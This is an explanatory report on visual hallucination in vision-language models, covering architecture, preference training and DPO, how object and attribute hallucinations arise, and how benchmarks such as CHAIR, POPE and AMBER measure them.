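# Visual hallucination in vision-language models and its effects on preference data

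## How vision-language models and preference training work

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to describe photographs, read documents and answer questions about what a picture contains. The answers are usually fluent, but some contain a visual hallucination, a statement about an image that the image does not support. For example, a model may mention a dog that is not in the picture or describe a grey wall as white.

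Developers try to reduce such errors with preference training. They collect pairs of responses to the same image and prompt, mark one as chosen and the other as rejected, and train the model to favour responses like the chosen one. These responses describe images, and a model often wrote them, so either response in a pair can contain false descriptions. The model can then learn patterns in the wording instead of the link between words and image that developers wanted it to learn. How easily this happens depends on how the model turns an image into words and what information a preference pair contains.

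### From image to answer

Most current vision-language models use three components to answer a prompt about an image, such as "Describe the image" for a photograph of two brown horses beside a grey fence. A vision encoder, a neural network already trained on images, divides the photograph into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then takes in the converted vectors and the prompt and writes the answer.

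*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a model built on this plan with about the simplest connector possible, a single matrix W. The language model receives H_v = W · Z_v, where Z_v is the encoder's output. Its successor LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network and takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes a later model built on the same design, in which the encoder turns one image into 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each and the connector expands each vector to 5,120 numbers. If the fence's colour is in that sequence at all, it is there as a pattern in the vectors for the patches that the fence covers, not as the word "grey".

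LLaVA-1.5 is old for this field, but much of the research on hallucination and preference data still uses it, and its basic architecture is still in use. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, the patch vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token (a token is a word or a piece of a word, and its embedding is the vector that represents it). Qwen3-VL has the same three components, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Its connector merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token, and extra connections add features from three depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, giving finer visual detail another route into the model. Other models have no separate encoder and feed lightly processed patches directly into the language model. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026),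 in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, compared the two designs and found that encoder-free models needed more computation to reach the same accuracy on image data at every scale they measured. They predict that the gap will close at larger scales, and will close last on tasks that depend heavily on perception, such as captioning.

Whatever the design, the answer comes out one token at a time. Write v for the image, x for the prompt and y for the response. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the response so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

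π(y | x, v) = π(y₁ | x, v) × π(y₂ | x, v, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, v, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the model has written "Two brown horses stand beside a". For the next token, it might give "grey" a probability of 0.5, "white" 0.3 and "blue" 0.001. (These figures and the later ones about the horses are invented.) If the software samples from this distribution, about three answers in ten will continue with "white", and the rest of the sentence will then describe a white fence.

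The same model can also produce a probability for the response without the image, π(y | x). *Language Bias in LVLMs* (Chen and Li, 2026) compares π(y | x, v) with π(y | x) to measure how much of a response the text alone makes likely. This text-only expectation is the language prior. In the example, it favours "white", assuming that white fences often appear with horses in written English. "White fence" is therefore an error that the language prior makes likely. "Blue fence" is also false, but neither the image nor the prior makes it likely. The difference between a plausible error and an arbitrary one matters a great deal once training starts to penalize them.

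### Objects, attributes and relations

Researchers usually classify visual hallucinations by what the false statement is about. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) distinguishes three types. An object hallucination adds something that is not in the image, such as a dog sleeping by a fence when there is no dog. An attribute hallucination gives a false property to something in the image, such as the wrong color for a fence or a count of three horses when there are two. A relation hallucination misstates how two things in the image are related, such as saying that a horse is jumping over a fence when it is standing beside it.

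Papers draw the lines between these categories differently. The scheme above treats number as an attribute, along with colour, size, shape and material, but *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) counts it among the basic facts about objects and puts relations under a broader heading of scene-level errors. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) treats even a spatial relation such as "person near the door" as an attribute. Two papers that report a rate of attribute hallucination may therefore have counted different errors. From here on, this report treats number as an attribute and position relative to another object as a relation.

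Object and attribute hallucinations also differ in which words count as wrong. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset for locating hallucinations token by token, marks only the noun when an object is invented. For a false attribute, it marks both the property and the object it belongs to, so both words in "white fence" count as hallucinated. This is reasonable because the error is in the combination, and each word may be correct elsewhere. *AMBER* (2023), a benchmark that tests each type separately, found that early models had more difficulty with attributes than with whether objects were present.

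### Supervised fine-tuning

A model learns to answer prompts about images by imitation. Developers give it an image, a prompt and a reference response, and adjust its parameters to make that response more probable. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = − Σ log π(y_t | x, v, y_<t),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. If the reference response has "grey" at the point where the model gives it a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it would add 2.30, and the correction would be stronger.

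Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connector, on 595,000 images with captions, and kept the encoder and the language model fixed. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples, with the encoder still fixed. Language-only GPT-4 wrote the responses in those examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. Training for Qwen3-VL also starts with the connector alone, but then updates all three components together, on far more data.

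The loss at this stage covers only text, which affects every later stage. Chen, Ni and colleagues point out that visual tokens therefore receive a learning signal only when the text attends to them, meaning that the model uses them to compute a word. In their encoder-free model of 8 billion parameters, the share of attention going to visual tokens at one middle layer started at 0.217 and rose to 0.645 after a sudden drop in the loss. They hypothesize that the visual vectors were at first too uninformative to attract attention and so improved slowly. A pretrained encoder avoids this slow start, but its vectors also affect the loss only through the text.

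Imitation also contains no negative examples. Raising the probability of "grey" lowers the probability of the alternatives only because probabilities must add up to one. Nothing in the data marks "white" as a mistake. Preference training is meant to provide such negative examples.

### Preference pairs and reward models

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to gather preferences. The fine-tuned model produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. With images, a preference pair consists of the image v, the prompt x, a chosen response and a rejected response. Often another model picks the better response instead of a human, and some developers write or edit one of the responses themselves.

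To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a score r, its reward, and that the chance of preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(chosen preferred) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the description with the grey fence scores 2.0 and the one with the white fence scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that labellers would prefer the grey fence about 82 times in 100. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. The absolute level of a score therefore has no meaning in this scheme, and the formula can't be used to tell whether both responses are poor or both are false.

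A reward model is a network trained to produce such scores. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, built one from InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. They replaced the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, with a layer that outputs a single number. The network then takes in an image, a query and one answer, and returns a score. Training minimizes −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. With the scores above, the loss is 0.20. If the network had scored the white fence higher by the same margin, the loss would be 1.70, and the update would push the two scores towards the opposite order. The finished model is tested on unseen pairs by counting how often it scores the chosen response higher.

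The reward model can then train the model that generates responses, called the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses with high scores. Rafailov and colleagues write the goal as

maximize E[r(x, v, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

with the image added here to their text-only notation. E is the average over prompts and sampled responses, π_θ is the policy during training and π_ref is the reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before preference training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the price of moving. The price is there for a reason: a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and a policy with no restraint can drift to texts whose high scores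 mean nothing.

The score covers the response as a whole, so a description of the horses with seven accurate details and a hallucinated white fence receives one number. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies this as a central limitation of reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end of a response, because every token gets equal credit whether or not it was correct.

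Some rewards in recent models come from sources other than preference pairs. Qwen3-VL's reinforcement learning uses fixed rules for tasks where software can check the answer, and also uses judge models that compare a response with a reference answer. The reference answer provides information that a preference pair alone does not contain.

### Direct preference optimization

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is expensive and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same goal can be reached with one loss on the policy itself, a method they called direct preference optimization, or DPO. The argument is short. For any reward r, the policy that best satisfies the goal above has a known form:

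π*(y | x, v) = π_ref(y | x, v) · exp(r(x, v, y) / β) / Z(x, v).

The best policy is thus the reference model with each response made more or less probable according to its reward. Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, v, y) = β log( π*(y | x, v) / π_ref(y | x, v) ) + β log Z(x, v),

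and Z depends only on the prompt and the image, which are the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. What remains, with the trainable policy in place of the ideal one, is the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ( β log( π_θ(y_chosen | x, v) / π_ref(y_chosen | x, v) ) − β log( π_θ(y_rejected | x, v) / π_ref(y_rejected | x, v) ) ).

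This is the reward-model loss with the score replaced by β log(π_θ / π_ref), the implicit reward. The implicit reward is positive if training has made a response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. It is computed from the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to the response, so no separate reward network is needed.

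Implicit rewards are measured relative to the reference model. Before the first update, the policy is identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the predicted preference is σ(0) = 0.5 for every pair. β determines how far the policy must move from the reference to change that prediction. Chen and Li set β to 0.1 in their experiments on LLaVA-1.5. To reach the 82 per cent of the earlier example, the implicit rewards must differ by 1.5. At β = 0.1, this means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, while at β = 0.5 a factor of about 20 is enough. The loss therefore keeps pushing the policy further from the reference when β is small. Factors in the millions are less extreme than they sound, because the probability of a long response is a product of many small numbers.

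Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on text tasks with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat the older procedure. Their derivation carries over to images unchanged, but it describes the best possible policy for a given reward, and training on a limited set of pairs may produce a quite different one. The formula also leaves out practical choices, such as which parts of the model to train. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the InternVL3 models on preferences by updating only the language model, not the encoder or connector. With this setup, preference pairs can change how the model uses its visual vectors but not improve the vectors themselves.

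### One label for a whole response

Suppose the policy describes the photograph twice, first as "Two brown horses stand beside a grey fence" and then as "On a sunny afternoon, two horses are standing next to a white fence." A labeller prefers the first. She may have noticed the colour of the fence, but her choice would be recorded the same way if she had disliked the remark about the weather, wanted the horses' colour mentioned or simply preferred a shorter sentence. Reward-model training and DPO both use only the pair and this one label, which doesn't indicate that "white" was the wrong word.

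Building preference pairs more carefully helps. Suppose the rejected response is "Two brown horses stand beside a white fence" and the chosen response differs only in the fence's colour. Huang and colleagues write the implicit reward as a sum over tokens, so the six words before that colour contribute equally to both rewards and cancel in the difference. This leaves the colour and the word "fence", whose probability depends on the colour. The update now targets the error, but only because the pair was built to differ there.

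Even then, the reason for the preference is missing. "Grey" is preferred to "white" here because of what this photograph shows, but a policy that became more likely to write "grey fence" under every photograph of horses would also reduce the loss on this pair. "Blue" occurs in neither response, so the loss has no term for it, and its probability changes only as a side effect of changes to the probabilities of "grey" and "white".

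## How models invent objects and attributes, and how this is measured

When a model describes a grey fence as white, the mistake can have several causes. The vision encoder may have failed to encode the colour. The training text may have mentioned white fences so often that the model is biased towards the word "white", or it may have wrongly described the images it was paired with. An earlier wrong word in the answer can also make "white" a likely next word. Researchers have some evidence for each cause, but most of it concerns invented objects, which are much easier to count than false colours.

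### Lost visual detail

Fine detail can be lost when the encoder turns an image into vectors. *AMBER* lists this loss among the supposed causes of hallucination but relies on earlier work for the claim. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) tested it more directly on the captioning models of their time. They removed parts of one model and measured what share of the objects it mentioned were not in the picture. The share was 7.5 per cent for the complete model. It rose to 9.5 per cent when a plain average over image regions replaced the mechanism that selects regions, and to 17.8 per cent when the model had one summary vector for the whole image instead of regional detail.

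In newer models, it is hard to tell whether the encoder lost a detail or the language model failed to use it. In *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026) enlarged the part of each image that the model attended to most. LLaVA-1.5's score on questions about text in photographs rose from 49.3 to 58.1, and Qwen-VL's score on scanned documents rose from 77.3 to 84.1. Models had often attended to the right spot even when they answered wrongly, as when one read the bus number 727 as 720. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model received the evidence but gave it too little weight. However, enlarging a region also gives the encoder more patches for it, so the same gain would appear if details such as the last digit had been too small to encode.

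Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, found a case where some detail did get past the encoder. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B whether objects consisted of materials such as rubber, paper or leather, and it often wrongly answered "yes". A classifier they trained on the model's internal state at layer 28 of 36 cut the rate of false "yes" answers by 10.8 percentage points, but wrongly denied 5.6 points more of the true materials. Some information about the material was therefore present late in the language model but did not reach the answer.

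### Frequent and co-occurring objects

Objects that often appear together in training images also appear together in false descriptions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) examined four models on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined 80 kinds of objects. On average, between 42 and 55 per cent of the objects a model invented belonged to the ten most common kinds. In photographs with a dining table, between 56 and 66 per cent belonged to the ten kinds that most often accompany a dining table. These shares are less striking than they look, because common objects also make up a large part of what models mention correctly. A fair comparison would include the same shares for correctly mentioned objects.

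Rohrbach and colleagues ran a more controlled test by dividing COCO so that the pairs of objects in the test captions had never appeared together in training. The share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 per cent for one model and from 15.4 to 21.3 per cent for another. Three of the four models got worse, and the fourth used an object detector that had already been trained on the test images.

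Models seem to rely more on learned associations when the image is unclear. In one example, Zhou, Cui and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a knife and a plate, and "fork" became a more likely next word than "plate" (*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, 2024).

### False training text and errors that spread

Li and colleagues also suspect the training text. GPT-4, for instance, wrote training examples for LLaVA without seeing the images, so some may describe things the images do not show. InstructBLIP, whose training text came from existing public datasets, invented 2.6 per cent of the objects in its short captions, compared with 10.5 per cent for LLaVA. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged about 8 words and LLaVA's about 64, and the models differ in other ways. A better test would train one copy of the same model on accurate captions and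 another on faulty captions of equal length.

There is better evidence that errors spread within an answer. Rohrbach and colleagues ran a captioning model twice, the second time blocking every word for an object that was not in the image. Both runs produced the same words up to the first invented object. After that, the words differed 47.3 per cent of the time. That figure counts changed words of any kind, but some of the changes were new errors. For example, an invented cat led to an invented chair, and an invented dog led to an invented frisbee.

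Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which leaves more room for such chains. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, tested two reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka, and both hallucinated more than the original model. When the reasoning contained an invented object, the final answer usually did too; otherwise, it almost never did. But a difficult image could cause both errors separately, so this pattern alone does not prove that errors in the reasoning caused those in the answer.

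### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced a measure that researchers still use widely, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). A program picks out the words in a caption that name one of COCO's 80 kinds of object, with a list of synonyms so that "player" counts as a person. It then looks for each object among the outlined objects and in the captions that people wrote for the same image. An object that appears in neither place counts as hallucinated. There are two rates, one for mentions of objects and one for whole captions:

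CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

Consider three captions for the photograph of two brown horses beside a grey fence, which shows no people, dogs or benches.

| Caption | Objects that CHAIR counts | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Two brown horses stand beside a white fence. | horse | none |
| A horse and a dog stand beside a grey fence. | horse, dog | dog |
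| A man on a bench watches a horse. | person, bench, horse | person, bench |

Three of the six objects mentioned in the captions are false, so CHAIRi is 3/6, or 50 per cent. Two of the three captions contain a false object, so CHAIRs is 2/3, or 67 per cent.

The caption with the white fence gets a perfect score because "fence" is not one of the 80 kinds. CHAIR also measures only whether an object is present, so the colour would not count even if "fence" were included, and "three blue horses" would get a perfect score too.

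CHAIRs also depends on length, because it counts each description once, however long it is. The captions of 2018 had about nine words. Researchers now often ask for detailed descriptions, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) allows up to 512 tokens for them. If each mention of an object independently has a 5 per cent chance of being false, a caption with three mentions has a 14 per cent chance of containing an error, and a description with fifteen has a 54 per cent chance.

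Papers also differ in how they average. *AMBER* computes the object rate for each response and then takes the mean. For the three captions above, this gives (0 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or 39 per cent instead of 50.

Object HalBench, a benchmark based on CHAIR, compares the objects in a model's descriptions with COCO's labels. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses it and reports both rates. Object HalBench would miss the white fence for the same reason.

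### Yes-or-no questions and judges

Li and colleagues found that a small change to the prompt could double a CHAIR score, and they designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable test. It consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half of them about objects that are present. The absent objects are drawn at random, taken from the most common objects in the dataset, or taken from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a version with 27,000 questions. This version uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image for each way of choosing absent objects.

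In 2023 LLaVA answered "yes" to 95 per cent of the questions with randomly drawn objects, and was right 54 per cent of the time. The reasoning models that Fang and colleagues tested err more often by answering "no". On the questions about objects that usually accompany those in the picture, MM-Eureka had an accuracy of 83.5 per cent and an F1 score of 80.9. (F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model confirms.) If half the objects were present, these figures imply that MM-Eureka wrongly answered "yes" for only about 3 per cent of the absent objects and "no" for about 30 per cent of the present ones. An accuracy of 83.5 per cent on POPE therefore does not mean a hallucination rate of 16.5 per cent, since nearly all of these errors were omissions.

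AMBER has two parts. In the first, the model describes images and is scored on four metrics: CHAIR; Hal, the share of responses with an invented object; Cover, the share of annotated objects that the response mentions; and Cog, which counts invented objects that annotators had predicted from the scene. In the second, the model answers yes-or-no questions about absent objects, attributes, and whether two objects touch.

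MMHal-Bench uses a judge instead of a fixed list of objects. According to Wu and colleagues, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with human ones, produces a hallucination rate, and scores how informative the model's answers are. A false colour can count as an error, but the total does not show how many errors were about colour.

HallusionBench tests for errors caused by language habits and errors caused by visual illusions. Its two main scores are qAcc, the share of questions a model answers correctly for every version of the image, and fAcc, the share of images for which it answers every question correctly. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 39.6 per cent on qAcc and 34.9 per cent on fAcc, while LLaVA-1.5 scored 3.9 and 11.5 per cent. Some of the questions concern attributes, but papers usually report only the overall accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

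### Testing colour, number and material

Annotators can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a horse, but they disagree more about attributes. There are far more of them (VAW, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, has 620 attribute words), each belongs to a particular object, and many overlap. A chair can be both metal and steel, and one annotator may call a fence grey while another calls it off-white. A wrong label then causes a correct answer to be counted as a hallucination.

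Zhang and colleagues found that doubtful labels inflated the error rate for steel. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "yes" in 45.5 per cent of the cases where an object was labelled as not steel. But 18 of the 20 objects that received this answer were visibly metallic, and without the doubtful labels the rate was 4.5 per cent. The same check did not change the error rates for rubber, paper and leather, which were between 26 and 44 per cent.

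The simplest test that would catch the white fence is to ask the model, "Is the fence white?" AMBER includes such questions about state (which covers colour and shape), number and action. According to *Generate, but Verify* (2025), MME-Hall covers existence, count, position and colour. *H-POPE* (2024) extends POPE's approach to attributes, using a dataset that merges annotations from six sources. For *Mitigating Low-Level Visual Hallucinations Requires Self-Awareness*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) built a set of 2,990 images with questions about properties such as colour, lighting and blur, and included "I don't know" among the possible answers.

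Zhang and colleagues cover material as well as colour and state. They report the percentage of false attributes that each model accepted:

| Model | Colour | Material | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.8 | 15.7 | 25.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 31.6 | 19.5 | 25.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 47.2 | 25.8 | 32.5 |

The two newer models accepted about one false colour in three. But these questions suggested the colour, and a model that accepts "white" in a question may not write it unprompted. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the questions with a blank grey image. How strongly the model leaned towards "yes" on the blank image barely predicted which individual questions it got wrong, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.18. Colour words with a stronger leaning did have higher error rates, so the language prior may still partly explain the white fence.

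Fang and colleagues checked attributes in free-form descriptions by having a GPT-4 model compare each description with detailed human annotations and estimate how much of it was hallucinated. This method can catch errors that no preset question covers, such as a fence wrongly described as white, if the annotations include the fence's colour and the model's judgement is correct.

AMBER found that early models had more trouble with attributes than with objects, but a lower score on attributes does not always mean that a model accepts more false ones. LLaVA-1.5 rejected 71.5 per cent of the absent objects but only 51.0 per cent of the false attributes. GPT-4V rejected about 90 per cent of both, yet its F1 score was 82.2 for attributes and 94.5 for objects. The attribute score was lower because a quarter of its "no" answers about attributes were wrong. AMBER's object questions cover only absent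 objects, so "no" is always the correct answer to them.

### Fewer errors by writing less

A model can lower its hallucination rate by leaving things out. The caption "A horse" would score zero on both CHAIR rates. When Li and colleagues asked mPLUG-Owl, another 2023 model, for a "short caption", it wrote 36 words on average and had a CHAIRs of 25.4 per cent. When they asked for a "brief description", it wrote 98 words on average and its CHAIRs was 76.8 per cent.

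Differences in response length can also distort comparisons between models. In AMBER's tests, 30.7 per cent of GPT-4V's responses contained an invented object, against 23.6 per cent for Qwen-VL. But GPT-4V mentioned 67.1 per cent of the annotated objects, against 49.4 per cent for Qwen-VL, and made slightly fewer errors per object mentioned.

Preference training can have the same effect. When Zou and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT with their own method, the share of AMBER responses with an invented object fell from 49.7 to 26.4 per cent. Coverage also fell, from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent, so part of the gain may come from omission. With the same method, LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate fell from 40.4 to 14.9 per cent while its coverage rose from 50.1 to 59.3 per cent, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Hallucination rates alone would not show this difference. For this reason, *Exploring Causes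 and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* reports recall, which is also the share of annotated objects that a caption mentions, alongside CHAIR.

On yes-or-no questions, a model can avoid false "yes" answers by always answering "no". Zhang and colleagues accidentally produced a model that did this for materials when they retrained part of the vision side to correct errors about them. The model denied every material, including the correct ones. They also let Qwen2.5-VL-3B decline to answer. Declining 14.2 per cent of the material questions reduced its rate of false "yes" answers from 15.7 to 10.2 per cent, and declining 45.5 per cent reduced it to 4.8 per cent.

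Cover and recall count only objects. A model that stopped mentioning colours could write "Horses stand beside a fence" and never get a colour wrong, without lowering its Cover score. A test of attribute hallucination in free descriptions therefore also needs to count the true attributes the model mentions.

### Rates for current models

Zou and colleagues gave three models the same tests before any preference training. All figures are percentages, and higher is better only for Cover.

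| Model | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench CHAIRs | Object HalBench CHAIRi | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.6 | 21.1 | 54.6 | 40.7 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 8.7 | 49.7 | 61.1 | 11.3 | 6.6 | 40.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 8.8 | 40.4 | 50.1 | 54.7 | 26.5 | 59.2 |

The ranking depends on the benchmark. LLaVA-NeXT has the highest share of faulty responses on AMBER and the lowest on Object HalBench. On Object HalBench, its CHAIRi is close to Qwen2.5-VL's, but its CHAIRs is less than a third of Qwen2.5-VL's. Longer descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL would produce such a gap. The five reasoning models that Fang and colleagues tested on 300 COCO images had similar rates to Qwen2.5-VL, with CHAIRs of 36.7 to 44.0 per cent and CHAIRi of 7.4 to 8.6 per cent.

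Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Zhou and colleagues reported a CHAIRs of 66.8 per cent and a CHAIRi of 12.7 per cent in 2024. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a lower CHAIRs for the same model, 52.3 per cent, but a CHAIRi about twice as high, 25.5 per cent. Zou and colleagues obtained similar figures in 2026. These scores are useful as a baseline within each paper, but they do not measure how often current models hallucinate.

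The 2026 results from Zhang, Zou, Fang and their colleagues also cover only open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so their object and attribute rates cannot be used as estimates for the much larger commercial models now in use.

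## How language priors override the image

The language prior can lead a model to call a fence white even when the photograph clearly shows a grey one. If a response's probability with the image, π(y | x, v), is close to its probability from the text alone, π(y | x), the photograph had little influence on that response. This is harmless for words like "a" or "beside", but not for the fence's colour, which only the photograph shows. Modality bias means relying on one kind of input, usually text, when the answer depends on another.

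### Weighing the image against the text

Take the unfinished sentence "Two brown horses stand beside a" again, with these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| white | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| grey | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Without the image, "grey" is a tenth as likely as "white". With the image, it is 1.67 times as likely. The image has therefore multiplied the odds of "grey" against "white" by 16.7:

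odds with the image = odds without the image × effect of the image

1.67 = 0.10 × 16.7

That makes "grey" the more likely word. Now suppose the sentence starts with "On a pretty farm in Kentucky", and that this raises the text-only probability of "white" to 0.80 and lowers that of "grey" to 0.02. The text-only odds of "grey" against "white" are then 0.025. If the image again multiplies the odds by 16.7, they rise to 0.42, and "white" is still about 2.4 times as likely as "grey". The image would have to multiply the odds by more than 40 to make "grey" more likely.

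This calculation measures how much the image changed the answer, not how much information the model extracted from the image. An effect of 1, meaning no change, could come from a dark photograph, an encoder that lost the colour or a language model that did not use the colour. Preference training can also change how much the image affects the answer by making some responses more likely even without an image.

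Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, measured next-word probabilities for unfinished sentences, each paired with a picture that contradicts the usual ending. For "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent from the text alone. When it also had a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, "moon" fell to 17 per cent and "sun" reached 26 per cent. Across 436 sentences with pictures, the image decided most endings, but LLaVA-NeXT still preferred the usual one 27 per cent of the time and Gemma 3 12B 24 per cent.

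### Removing the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described visual details without expressing any doubt more than 60 per cent of the time on average. When the prompt included extra instructions of a kind common in model evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100 per cent of the time. They invented licence plate numbers, expiry dates and medical diagnoses.

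The invented content was not always the most ordinary possibility. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. The model named some disease more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. This may be because a request for a diagnosis suggests that something is wrong.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. The models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average, but some of that came from lucky guesses. GPT-5.1 scored 76 per cent on MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, and 48 per cent without the images. Random guessing among four options would score 25 per cent, so the text accounted for about 23 points above chance and the images added another 28. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the non-visual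 part of the score was larger than the visual part for every model and benchmark they tested, but for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro that is true only if the non-visual part includes lucky guesses.

GPT-5.1 generally did worse when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when the image was left out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was lower in 23 categories and higher in only 5. Benchmark designers often use such guesses to find questions that a model can answer without the image, so they probably miss some of these questions.

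The wording of a question about an image can reveal a surprising amount about the answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On unseen questions, it beat every image-reading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Reward models can learn similar shortcuts from preference pairs.

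One proposed remedy is to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. The filter removes questions that a model answered correctly from the text or by luck, but keeps those where the text pointed to a wrong answer. The low score is therefore partly a result of the selection and is a poor estimate of GPT-5.1's visual ability.

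### Images that contradict common knowledge

An altered image, unlike a missing one, gives the model evidence against its expectations. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

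Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, correctly answered every question about unaltered pictures of familiar subjects. When the pictures were altered, the models' average accuracy was 17.05 per cent, and 75.70 per cent of their answers matched the answer for the unaltered version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was only 2.12 per cent. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image raised overall accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did similarly badly. People with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 per cent.

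Poor counting explains part of this result. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the share of familiar answers fell by 41 points but the share of correct answers rose by only 21, so other wrong answers must have replaced many of the familiar ones. One of the seven tasks used grids of dots or tally marks invented for the test, so the models had no well-known number to recall. They still scored only 22.44 per cent, and 43.45 per cent of their answers matched the pattern of the surrounding cells, which is a bias from the rest of the image rather than from a remembered number.

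ViLP and VLind-Bench, two other benchmarks of 2025, also use pictures that contradict common knowledge. VLind-Bench first checks whether a model knows the relevant facts and can perceive the picture, so that other weaknesses are not counted as reliance on text. Vo and colleagues list top scores of 70.0 per cent on ViLP, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 89.4 per cent on VLind-Bench, by GPT-4o. The best model on their test scored 20.25 per cent. VLind-Bench uses yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50 per cent, while most tasks in Vo and colleagues' test require an exact count, so the three scores cannot be used to compare how strongly the models rely on text.

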